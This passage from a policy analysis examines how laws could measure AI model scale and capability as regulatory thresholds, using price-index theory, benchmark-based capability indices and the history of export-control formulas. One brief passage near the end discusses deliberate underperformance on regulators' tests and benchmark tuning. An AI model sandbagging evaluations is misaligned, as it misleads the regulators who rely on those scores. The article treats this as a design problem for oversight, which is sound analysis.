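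A second result says what circularity costs. Suppose a formula passes circularity and these six tests: positivity, continuity (a tiny change in the data never makes the index jump), identity, proportionality (doubling every current price doubles the index), unit invariance and monotonicity. Diewert proves that it must then be a weighted geometric mean with constant weights, a result that goes back to Konüs and Byushgens in 1926. With the roles of prices and quantities exchanged, the only possible scale index is

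scale of B / scale of A = (*x*₁ᴮ / *x*₁ᴬ)^*α*₁ × (*x*₂ᴮ / *x*₂ᴬ)^*α*₂ × …

where the *x*'s are the characteristics of models A and B, and the *α*'s are positive constants that add up to one.

In *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, Eichhorn (1976) proved that a weakened version of Irving Fisher's tests is inconsistent as a set, but that dropping any one test makes the rest consistent.

Irving Fisher gave up circularity because it requires constant weights, which he thought were wrong in theory. Comparing the United States with England, he argued, calls for different weights from comparing the United States with France. This is a good argument when the aim is to compare two places as accurately as possible. But a law has to put every model on one scale and treat it the same way whichever model it is compared with, so circularity matters more for a law than weights that suit each pair.

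The index at the start of this section has the required form, and the geometric mean of active and total parameters is the version with equal weights. Training compute does not satisfy proportionality, because under the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples compute. The square root of compute does satisfy it, and it ranks models in the same order as compute does.

A weighted sum with constant weights, such as *a* × *A* + (1 − *a*) × *T*, also passes circularity. Its equivalent in price statistics is the Lowe index, which uses the same basket in every period. The proof does not cover this index because the basket need not come from either of the periods compared. Diewert and Shimizu point out that it passes the unit test only if the statistician restates the basket whenever the units change.

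The choice between a weighted sum and a weighted product can change the ranking even when the weights are the same, so a law that specified only the weights might not settle which model ranks higher. With a sum, Llama overtakes DeepSeek-V3 when active parameters carry more than (671 − 405) / (671 − 37), or 42 per cent, of the weight. With a product, the threshold is 17 per cent. At a weight of 30 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 scores 481 billion by the sum, above Llama's 405 billion, but 281 billion by the product, below it.

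### Comparing many models at once

Multilateral methods compare a whole group of periods, countries or models together and make the results consistent within the group. The best known is GEKS, which takes its name from Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. It has three steps:

1. Take one model as the reference and calculate the Fisher index of every model relative to it.
2. Repeat this with each of the other models as the reference.
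3. For each model, take the geometric mean of its results across all the references.

For the three example models, DeepSeek-V3's scale relative to Llama's becomes (0.78 × 0.78 × 1.05)^(1/3), or 0.86, where the direct comparison counts twice and the route through Gemma counts once. All comparisons among the three models now agree. But without Gemma the ratio would be 0.78, so Gemma's release would have moved DeepSeek-V3 closer to Llama although neither model had changed. A regulatory trigger that used this method could bring an old model under the law because a competitor had released a new one.

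The country-product-dummy regression is another multilateral method, originally for comparing price levels between countries. It explains each price by the country and the product. Diewert and Shimizu describe the version that has time periods in place of countries. With models in place of countries and characteristics in place of products, it becomes

log (amount of characteristic *n* in model *i*) = *m*ᵢ + *c*ₙ + error

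The difference between two models' values of *m* is the logarithm of their relative scale. If every figure is available and has equal weight, this regression gives the geometric mean of the figures. That mean is 158 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 405 billion for Llama, a ratio of 0.39.

The regression is more useful when figures are missing, because it can still place a model by the characteristics its developer has published, but that placement can be wrong. Suppose DeepSeek had disclosed only the active count, and the regulator ran the regression on the three example models. Active and total counts are equal in Llama and Gemma, so the regression would score DeepSeek-V3 as if its counts were equal too, at 37 billion instead of 158 billion. Models of capability use a similar equation, with benchmarks in place of characteristics.

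### Chain drift and the linking of baskets

A regulator eventually has to replace an outdated reference model. One solution is a chained index, which compares each reference model with the one before it and multiplies the results. Price statisticians have found that such chains can produce large errors.

In Diewert and Shimizu's example, the sale ends and the price returns to 1. Customers still have plenty at home, so they buy 1 unit in the first period after the sale and their usual 10 in the second. By then every price and quantity is the same as at the start, so the index should be 1. Instead, because of an error called chain drift, the chained Laspeyres index is 1.872, Paasche 0.512, Fisher 0.979 and Törnqvist 0.972.

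The difference can be much larger in real data. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* examined 19 categories of supermarket goods, grouping sales over periods of different lengths. For a chained superlative index, the class that includes Fisher and Törnqvist, the choice of period changed the estimated price change by 0.28 to 29.73 per cent. For an index outside that class, the difference exceeded 46,000 per cent.

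Comparisons of models can produce the same effect. With the invented weights, a chain of Fisher indices from Llama to DeepSeek-V3 to Gemma and back to Llama ends at 0.74 rather than 1, which would make Llama about a quarter smaller than itself.

Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, lists four remedies, and each has a cost:

- Keep the same base period. The result depends on which period it is, and over time fewer of its products remain on sale.
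- Use a multilateral method. New data may require recalculating old results.
- Use the spending weights of a past year. These ignore buyers' later switches to cheaper products, which usually biases the index by 0.15 to 0.40 percentage points a year.
- Do without weights. Products that hardly anyone buys then count as much as popular ones.

Constant weights are the best of these options for a legal trigger, because an index that uses them passes the circularity test and so can't drift. Old weights would also bias a scale index, since developers can switch to characteristics that have little weight.

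When the regulator does change the weights, it has to link the new scale to the old one. Statistical offices face the same task because they usually can't revise a published consumer price index. They use a period that appears in both the old and the new calculation. A regulator could use a model that it has measured both ways:

linked reading = new reading × (link model's old reading / link model's new reading)

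Suppose it cuts the weight on active parameters from 50 to 20 per cent. Llama's reading is 405 billion under both sets of weights, but DeepSeek-V3's rises from 158 to 376 billion. A new dense model with 405 billion parameters would then get a linked reading of 405 billion if Llama is the link, but 170 billion if DeepSeek-V3 is. With a threshold of 200 billion, the law would cover the new model in the first case but not the second.

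Price statisticians have not settled on one link either. Diewert and Shimizu recount proposals to use the last period of the old calculation, its second period or one in the middle. Diewert thinks averaging over all possible links is probably safest. In the example, the geometric mean of the two results is 262 billion. A law would have to specify the link in advance, or a technical update could quietly change which models the law covers.

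### When one component hides another

Combining several characteristics into one number lets a high value of one make up for a low value of another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns about this in rankings of countries. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although their social conditions would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

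A geometric mean therefore suits someone who wants to reward balance. A regulator of dangerous abilities may want the opposite. If the four scores measured what a model could contribute to four kinds of attack, the model with a 21 might well be more dangerous, yet its geometric mean would be far lower than the other model's. When no goal should compensate for another, the handbook recommends methods that don't let a high score make up for a low one. For dangerous abilities, the simplest such method would be a separate threshold for each.

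Offsetting is less of a problem for parameters and training tokens, because more of one can make up for less of the other, within limits. But a product is zero if any factor is zero, so an index that included the compute used to run a teacher model would give every model trained without a teacher a scale of zero.

The handbook also notes that including two closely correlated indicators can count the same thing twice. For example, an index that gave equal weight to active parameters, total parameters and training tokens would count a dense model's size twice as heavily as its data, because its active and total parameter counts are equal.

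### Who should choose the weights?

Statistical methods can suggest weights, but the OECD handbook concludes that weights "are essentially value judgements". It ranks 23 countries on technological achievement from the same data, using five weighting methods. Finland comes first or joint first under all five, but Norway's rank varies from 5th to 16th. Giving everything equal weight is also a judgement, and may only disguise a lack of evidence.

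A geometric index with constant weights and precisely defined inputs meets several of the requirements for a legal trigger by construction. Like a hedonic measure with published coefficients, it is reproducible and can be calculated before training. An unchanged model keeps the same score when other models are released. Adding parameters or data can never lower the score, and a developer who disputes the result can point to the step that is wrong.

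A scale measure's ability to compare different model designs depends on its weights. Much of its resistance to manipulation does too, because a developer can cut back on whatever is weighted most heavily. Outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses enough information, whichever formula is used.

According to the handbook, an index without objective weights can still have value if its makers are open about their choices and test how much the results depend on them. DeepSeek-V3's score depends heavily on the choice of weights. The usable conversion methods imply a weight on active parameters between 15 and 88 per cent. If the threshold were Llama's 405 billion parameters, most of that range would leave DeepSeek-V3 outside the law, but a legislature could bring it in by choosing a weight of 15 per cent instead of 20.

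## Can a capability index serve as the trigger?

A capability index is a single score for a model's ability, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. It depends only on the model's answers, so it applies equally to dense, mixture-of-experts and distilled models. One such index, proposed to the European Commission, puts DeepSeek-V3 above the line and Llama 3.1 405B below it, the reverse of the result under the EU's compute threshold. But a developer can calculate an index only after training, and the score can change a lot with the test conditions.

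### The proposal to the European Commission

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests measuring high-impact capabilities directly instead of using compute as a proxy. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

Their method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The calculation has three steps:

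1. Standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all four benchmarks have the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the standardised results that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.
3. Apply the same weights to any new model.

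Once the averages, standard deviations and weights are fixed, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

score = 2.60 × *P* + 3.27 × *G* + 2.30 × *M* + 1.98 × *H* − 5.25

*P*, *G*, *M* and *H* are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. Once standardised, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares of 23 to 26 per cent. The weights in the formula differ mainly because step 1 divides by each benchmark's standard deviation. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 24 on HumanEval, so one more point on GPQA Diamond raises the score 1.65 times as much as one more point on HumanEval. This difference depends on which models are in the table and is unrelated to how much science questions matter to a regulator.

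The regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a score of 0.99. They add that by July 2025 a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1, would have been more realistic.

### Scoring the example models

Llama 3.1 405B's score is

2.60 × 0.732 + 3.27 × 0.359 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

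The study gives 0.52, because it uses unrounded weights.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |

DeepSeek-V3 is well above the threshold, although it took less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, including GPT-4o. Rounding would matter in a legal text, because GPT-4o scores 0.98 with the published weights, just below the threshold it defines.

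The study did not test Gemma 3 27B. Google DeepMind reports that the model scores 67.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so it would need a weighted average of about 59 per cent on the other three benchmarks to reach the threshold. GPT-4o averaged 57 per cent on those three, and Llama averaged 51 per cent.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that averages the four benchmark results with equal weight. It places the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. They think this version loses very little, and it is easier to explain to a developer or a court.

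The full proposal adds two tests of models working as agents: a sample of SWE-bench Verified and a shortened version of MLE-Bench, which sets machine-learning engineering tasks. These tests are expensive, so weak models would skip them. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The remaining models must score at least 40 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 45 per cent on MATH level 5 before they take the full set. Hobbhahn and colleagues present these percentages as illustrations.

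A model can drop out at an early step even if its final score would be high. A model with 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro and perfect results on the other three benchmarks would score 3.96, more than any model in the table, but it would drop out at the first step. Small distilled models are the most likely to have results like these, because they can be good at mathematics while storing fewer facts. The second step is also ambiguous about whether a model drops out if it misses one mark or only if it misses both. This affects Llama, which misses the mark on GPQA Diamond but just passes on MATH.

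### How saturation compresses the scale

A model that answered every question correctly would score 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini, the highest scorer in the table, is 1.79 points below this maximum and 2.11 points above GPT-4o, so no later model, however capable, could lead o3-mini by as much as o3-mini leads GPT-4o.

If one model gets 97 per cent on all four benchmarks and another gets 99 per cent, their index scores differ by only 0.20. That is less than half the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, although the second model makes a third as many mistakes as the first. Errors in the answer keys make the best models even harder to compare, because correct answers can be marked wrong.

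The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as they improve. Under saturation, when the best models all score close to the maximum, this moves the threshold into the part of the scale where differences are smallest. A threshold fixed at GPT-4o's level would avoid this problem, since much stronger models would still score clearly above it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore drop a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months, with help from an expert group. They already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro soon would be.

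Each review would create the same linking problem that price indices have. Principal-component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so the regulator would have to run the old models on each new benchmark or estimate their results. It would also have to retest the reference model, because new weights give it a new score. A model could then cross the threshold without having changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect models to leave the covered group as the threshold rises, which suits the EU's definition but not a law aimed at absolute danger.

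### How robust is the score?

The annexes report tests of whether the ranking survives changes in the data. The 33 models make 528 pairs, and the reported rank correlations show how many pairs change order. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result reversed 9 pairs. Noise of 5 points reversed 23, and removing any one benchmark reversed 18 to 23. Keeping only two benchmarks reversed 31 to 53. Even when Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated the weights from three models, the average rank correlation with the original was 0.81. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the tests preliminary.

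For a legal threshold, the order of all 33 models matters less than the position of the few near the threshold. Mistral Large scores 0.94, which is 0.05 below GPT-4o. With the published weights, noise of 2.5 points in each result gives the score a standard deviation of 0.13, so Mistral Large would cross a threshold fixed at GPT-4o's score about one time in three. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider this amount of noise large. Averaging several runs would reduce it, but some models will always be close to the threshold.

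The example data also contain mistakes. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a weak model from 2023, at 73 per cent on MATH level 5, above DeepSeek-V3 at 66 per cent. The Llama figure may be one of the missing entries that the study filled in statistically. Such errors affect every model's score, because they change the averages and standard deviations that the formula uses. The study presents the table as a proof of concept, and a regulator would need much cleaner data.

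### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index can compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 results, about a fifth of the results that a complete table would hold. It builds on item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The equation is

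expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model's expected score rises from 25 per cent at an index of 140 to 72 per cent at 150. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it rises from 39 to 59 per cent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

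The calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. When some models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, so models that took only one of them can be placed on the same scale. The equation does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted results lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

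The index has no maximum, but it becomes less precise as benchmarks saturate. On a benchmark like ARC-AGI, an error of one percentage point moves the implied capability by about 0.2 index points when the score is around 50 per cent, and by 2 to 3.3 points when it is around 98 per cent. The larger error is as big as the gaps between leading models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had since taken the top two places.

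Epoch AI publishes an uncertainty range with each score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6. If a law covered every model at or above GPT-5's 150, this model would fall just outside, but its range includes scores on both sides of the threshold. A legislature would have to decide whether to use the central estimate or one end of the range. Using the upper end would miss fewer dangerous models and give developers a reason to supply more test results, since more data usually narrows the range.

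An unchanged model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models and benchmarks. The two anchors fix the unit but not the positions of the models between or beyond them. A regulator could freeze the benchmark difficulties and slopes between official updates, so that only a model's own results affected its score.

### The same structure as a price regression

Epoch AI's equation has nearly the same form as the country-product-dummy regression, which adds one term for the model and one for the characteristic. If *s* is the expected score, rearranging the equation and taking logarithms gives

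log (*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *α* × *C* − *α* × *D*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. If every benchmark had a slope of 1, the right-hand side would be *C* − *D*, one term for the model plus one for the benchmark. Epoch AI's version gives each benchmark its own slope, so scores on some benchmarks can respond more strongly to capability than scores on others.

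The logarithm of DeepSeek-V3's ratio of right to wrong answers exceeds Llama's by 0.16 on MMLU-Pro, 0.78 on GPQA Diamond, 0.86 on MATH level 5 and 0.45 on HumanEval. In the simple version of the index, which assumes complete data and equal slopes, the difference in capability is the average of these four gaps, 0.57. DeepSeek-V3 therefore gets, on average, about 1.8 times as many right answers per wrong answer as Llama.

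If DeepSeek had published only its MMLU-Pro result, a regression on these two models would give a difference of 0.16, or a ratio of 1.2. A developer's choice of which results to publish can therefore change its model's reading, just as a missing parameter count did in the regression on size. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, and a regulator could remove it by prescribing the tests.

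The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each question counts, sometimes by accident. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double the influence of its questions. They use only each benchmark's overall score because results for individual questions are often unavailable, but a regulator could demand those results.

Question-level results would also let a regulator test models with fewer questions. A question with slope 1 provides information about capability in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model answers correctly. A hundred questions that a model gets right half the time therefore measure its capability as precisely as about 1,280 questions that it gets right 98 per cent of the time. A regulator that knew the difficulty of each question could use a short test matched to the model and keep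 the other questions secret for later. This works only if the questions measure the same ability.

### Is one number enough?

A single number captures a good deal of what benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues' equation explains an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Their capability estimates also predict the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. They explain 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks.

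In the European example, the first principal component explains 69 per cent of the variation, the second 18 per cent and the third 6 per cent. The score therefore omits almost a third of the variation, and only some of this is noise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. They cite an analysis that found a second component, named "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

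The ranking of the strongest recent models also depends on the subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A threshold of 165 would cover only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software index.

Researchers have extended Epoch AI's equation to four abilities: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, working as an agent, and answering older kinds of exam question. This version predicts unseen results better than a version with a single ability. But results are available for only about 6 per cent of the possible pairings of model and test, and repeated calculations gave different answers until the researchers added assumptions, including that a new model in a family is usually better than the one before. That assumption is sensible for research but awkward in a law,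 because a model's score would depend partly on when its developer released it.

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a procedure designed by Zhou and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by rating in advance how much each question demands of several abilities. A model's profile then shows the level of demand the model can usually handle for each ability. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies ADeLe to a different legal question, whether a model is general-purpose at all. It starts from 14 cognitive abilities and reduces them to four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

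Burden and colleagues still have to combine the four results to get a yes or no. They compare arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means without prescribing one. The harmonic mean gives the most weight to a model's weakest area, which suits a legal test of whether a model is general, but not a test for a single dangerous skill.

### Which test conditions should count?

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on test conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a special adapter on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. If ARC-AGI-3 had the average weight of the four benchmarks in the European formula, this difference would change the model's score by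 0.75, which is more than the gap of 0.47 between Llama and GPT-4o.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its results for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other setup uses an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

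The score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the highest reasoning setting and 17.5 per cent at a low one. With the adapter, it scored more than 96 per cent at every setting.

Test conditions can change which model ranks first. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard setup, to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter, to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

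Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify the test conditions in detail. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model reasons step by step without seeing worked examples, and testers average three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, where they use one. For the agent tests, the model gets a few basic tools for running commands and editing code. They argue that the regulator needs only the differences between models, not each model's best possible performance.

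A table by Hobbhahn and colleagues shows that testing models under identical conditions can still be unfair. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, scored −2.66, below even Llama 2 7B, because it kept reaching the token limit before submitting an answer. The researchers acknowledge that the test failed, but a law that applied the result mechanically would have exempted one of the strongest open models of its time.

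A regulator worried about misuse should count the best result from any setup that users could reasonably build, since users will not be limited to the official test conditions. Burden and colleagues also recommend considering the parts of the surrounding system that affect a model's performance, as well as the model itself. Counting the best result makes the measure harder to reproduce, because someone may later find a better setup.

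### Could a law rely on the index?

The index can't replace compute as an early warning, because a developer must finish at least one version of the model before running the tests. Post-training can then raise the score, so the law would need to specify which version to test and when to repeat the tests.

A developer could try to forecast the score from compute. Ho and colleagues fitted

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

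Here *F* is training compute, *k* shows how strongly capability rises with it, and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. Across three generations of Llama models, *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A tenfold increase in compute would therefore add between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability on the original scale, where GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the 0.18-unit gap between those estimates equals about four months of progress. Changes in a developer's training methods add further uncertainty. A forecast like this could prompt a developer to prepare for testing, but it is too rough to determine which duties apply.

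After release, outsiders can check an index much more easily than a parameter count or a compute figure. Anyone with ordinary paid access can ask the model the benchmark questions without seeing its parameters or training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest choosing benchmarks that cost at most about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person at most three days to set up. They also argue that benchmark results reflect the quality of training data, which compute does not measure.

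They also respond to the risk of deliberate underperformance, arguing that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation and that a higher score obtained by the regulator with the same methods would override the developer's own. Scores can also be too high. Epoch AI warns that some developers tune their models to particular benchmarks, with some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. For an early trigger, an inflated score is less harmful than a deflated one, because further testing can clear a model that was wrongly included.

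High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Their successors top the general index, but Hong found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

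The most serious objection is that the benchmarks leave some capabilities out. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate index for cyber skills. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general score. A highly specialised model can also get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

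Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose their test only for high-impact capabilities as the AI Act defines them, and leave open whether it is suitable for identifying systemic risk. A general index matches the EU's definition more closely than compute does. To cover the catastrophic risks in the New York and Illinois laws, an index would need a separate score and threshold for each ability that could cause such harm.

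## What happened when other regulators built scale measures?

Governments have long used formulas to decide which computers a company may export, how much capital a bank must hold and how much tax a motorist owes. In each case firms adapted to the formula. Nvidia designed special chips for China, large banks shrank their balance sheets at the end of the year, and British engine makers changed the shape of their cylinders.

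### Export controls on supercomputers

From 1991 to 2006 the United States rated computers for export by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, wrote in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that such a rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number.

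CTP included operations on short numbers, which cheap mass-market processors could do very fast to handle sound and video. It therefore overstated these processors' scientific power by up to a factor of two. It arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and that mattered most for national security. Calculating CTP sometimes required secret design details, and even with them experts had trouble agreeing on the answer.

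In April 2006 the bureau replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + …

*R* is each processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Most computers with an APP above 0.75 needed a licence for many destinations.

The weights convert between designs, much as an equivalent dense size would for mixture-of-experts models. Officials based them on how much of their peak speed the two kinds of machine achieved on real applications. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the 0.3 weight "a rough approximation". Officials also considered counting processors, or including the speed of memory and connections, but rejected these ideas because they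 were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to reveal more secrets.

Leaving the connections between processors out of the measure had odd results. The guide rates a Cray XT3, with 1,024 ordinary processors on a special network, at 1.6, more than twice the limit. It rates a cluster of four-processor servers on an ordinary Ethernet network at 0.006, however many servers the cluster has. A cluster of 256 such servers would have as many processors as the Cray, each with the same peak speed, but 1/256 of its rating. Controlling such clusters might have achieved little, because China already had some among the world's 500 fastest computers.

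The change of formula also raised the linking problem familiar from price indices. To convert several older limits, the bureau looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. Using an Intel 386, it converted a limit of 6 million operations per second to an APP of 0.00001. Another chip with the same CTP could have produced a different limit. The bureau also found that one provision still contained a figure of 500 million operations per second, which officials had repeatedly overlooked when raising the main limit.

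Later updates were slow. The United States sets these limits with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, and the president must report to Congress before raising them. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the members agreed on a higher APP limit in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011.

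### How Nvidia designed around the first chip limits

APP is a poor measure for AI chips. Developers train models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero. In October 2022 the bureau introduced separate limits for chips. It now calls the main measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

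The short-number arithmetic that officials had removed in 2006 as a distortion was now what they most needed to measure.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached a TPP of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the second condition. One of these chips was the H800, on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3. The H800 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its slower connections kept it outside the rule.

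In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Export Compliance Daily gives the limits, which define two categories of controlled chip:

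| TPP | Upper category | Lower category | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density | – | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | 1.6 to 5.92 | Below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – | Any density |

A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes both categories only if it is larger than 750 square millimetres, and one with a TPP just under 4,800 would need 3,000 square millimetres. A manufacturer can still design to these limits, but the chip will be slow for its size, and a buyer who combines many of them will pay for a lot of silicon.

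The new limits also covered chips for video games, so the bureau had to add a test of a chip's purpose, which is harder to verify than its speed. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

The corrected rule took effect on 17 November 2023, about 13 months after the first. Companies had asked for more notice of such changes, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The bureau also simplified the calculation after one company complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rule.

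### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has since relaxed its limits for some sales to China and extended its controls to the use of chips elsewhere. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters that meet certain conditions get a case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of refusal, for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits.

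Two of the conditions make it harder to misstate a chip's rating. An independent American laboratory must test a sample that it chooses from every shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip's specification since launch.

The United States now also uses TPP to set a tariff. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that a 25 per cent tariff applies to certain chips that have a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and exceed a memory limit. A manufacturer could avoid the tariff by making a chip slower or faster, so that its TPP falls outside that range.

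Another rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

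About 760 chips like the H800 would reach this limit. Those chips could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, based on DeepSeek's reported total of 2.788 million chip-hours. The limit applies to computing capacity at any one time, so a customer could stay below it and still accumulate a large amount of training compute by running the chips for longer.

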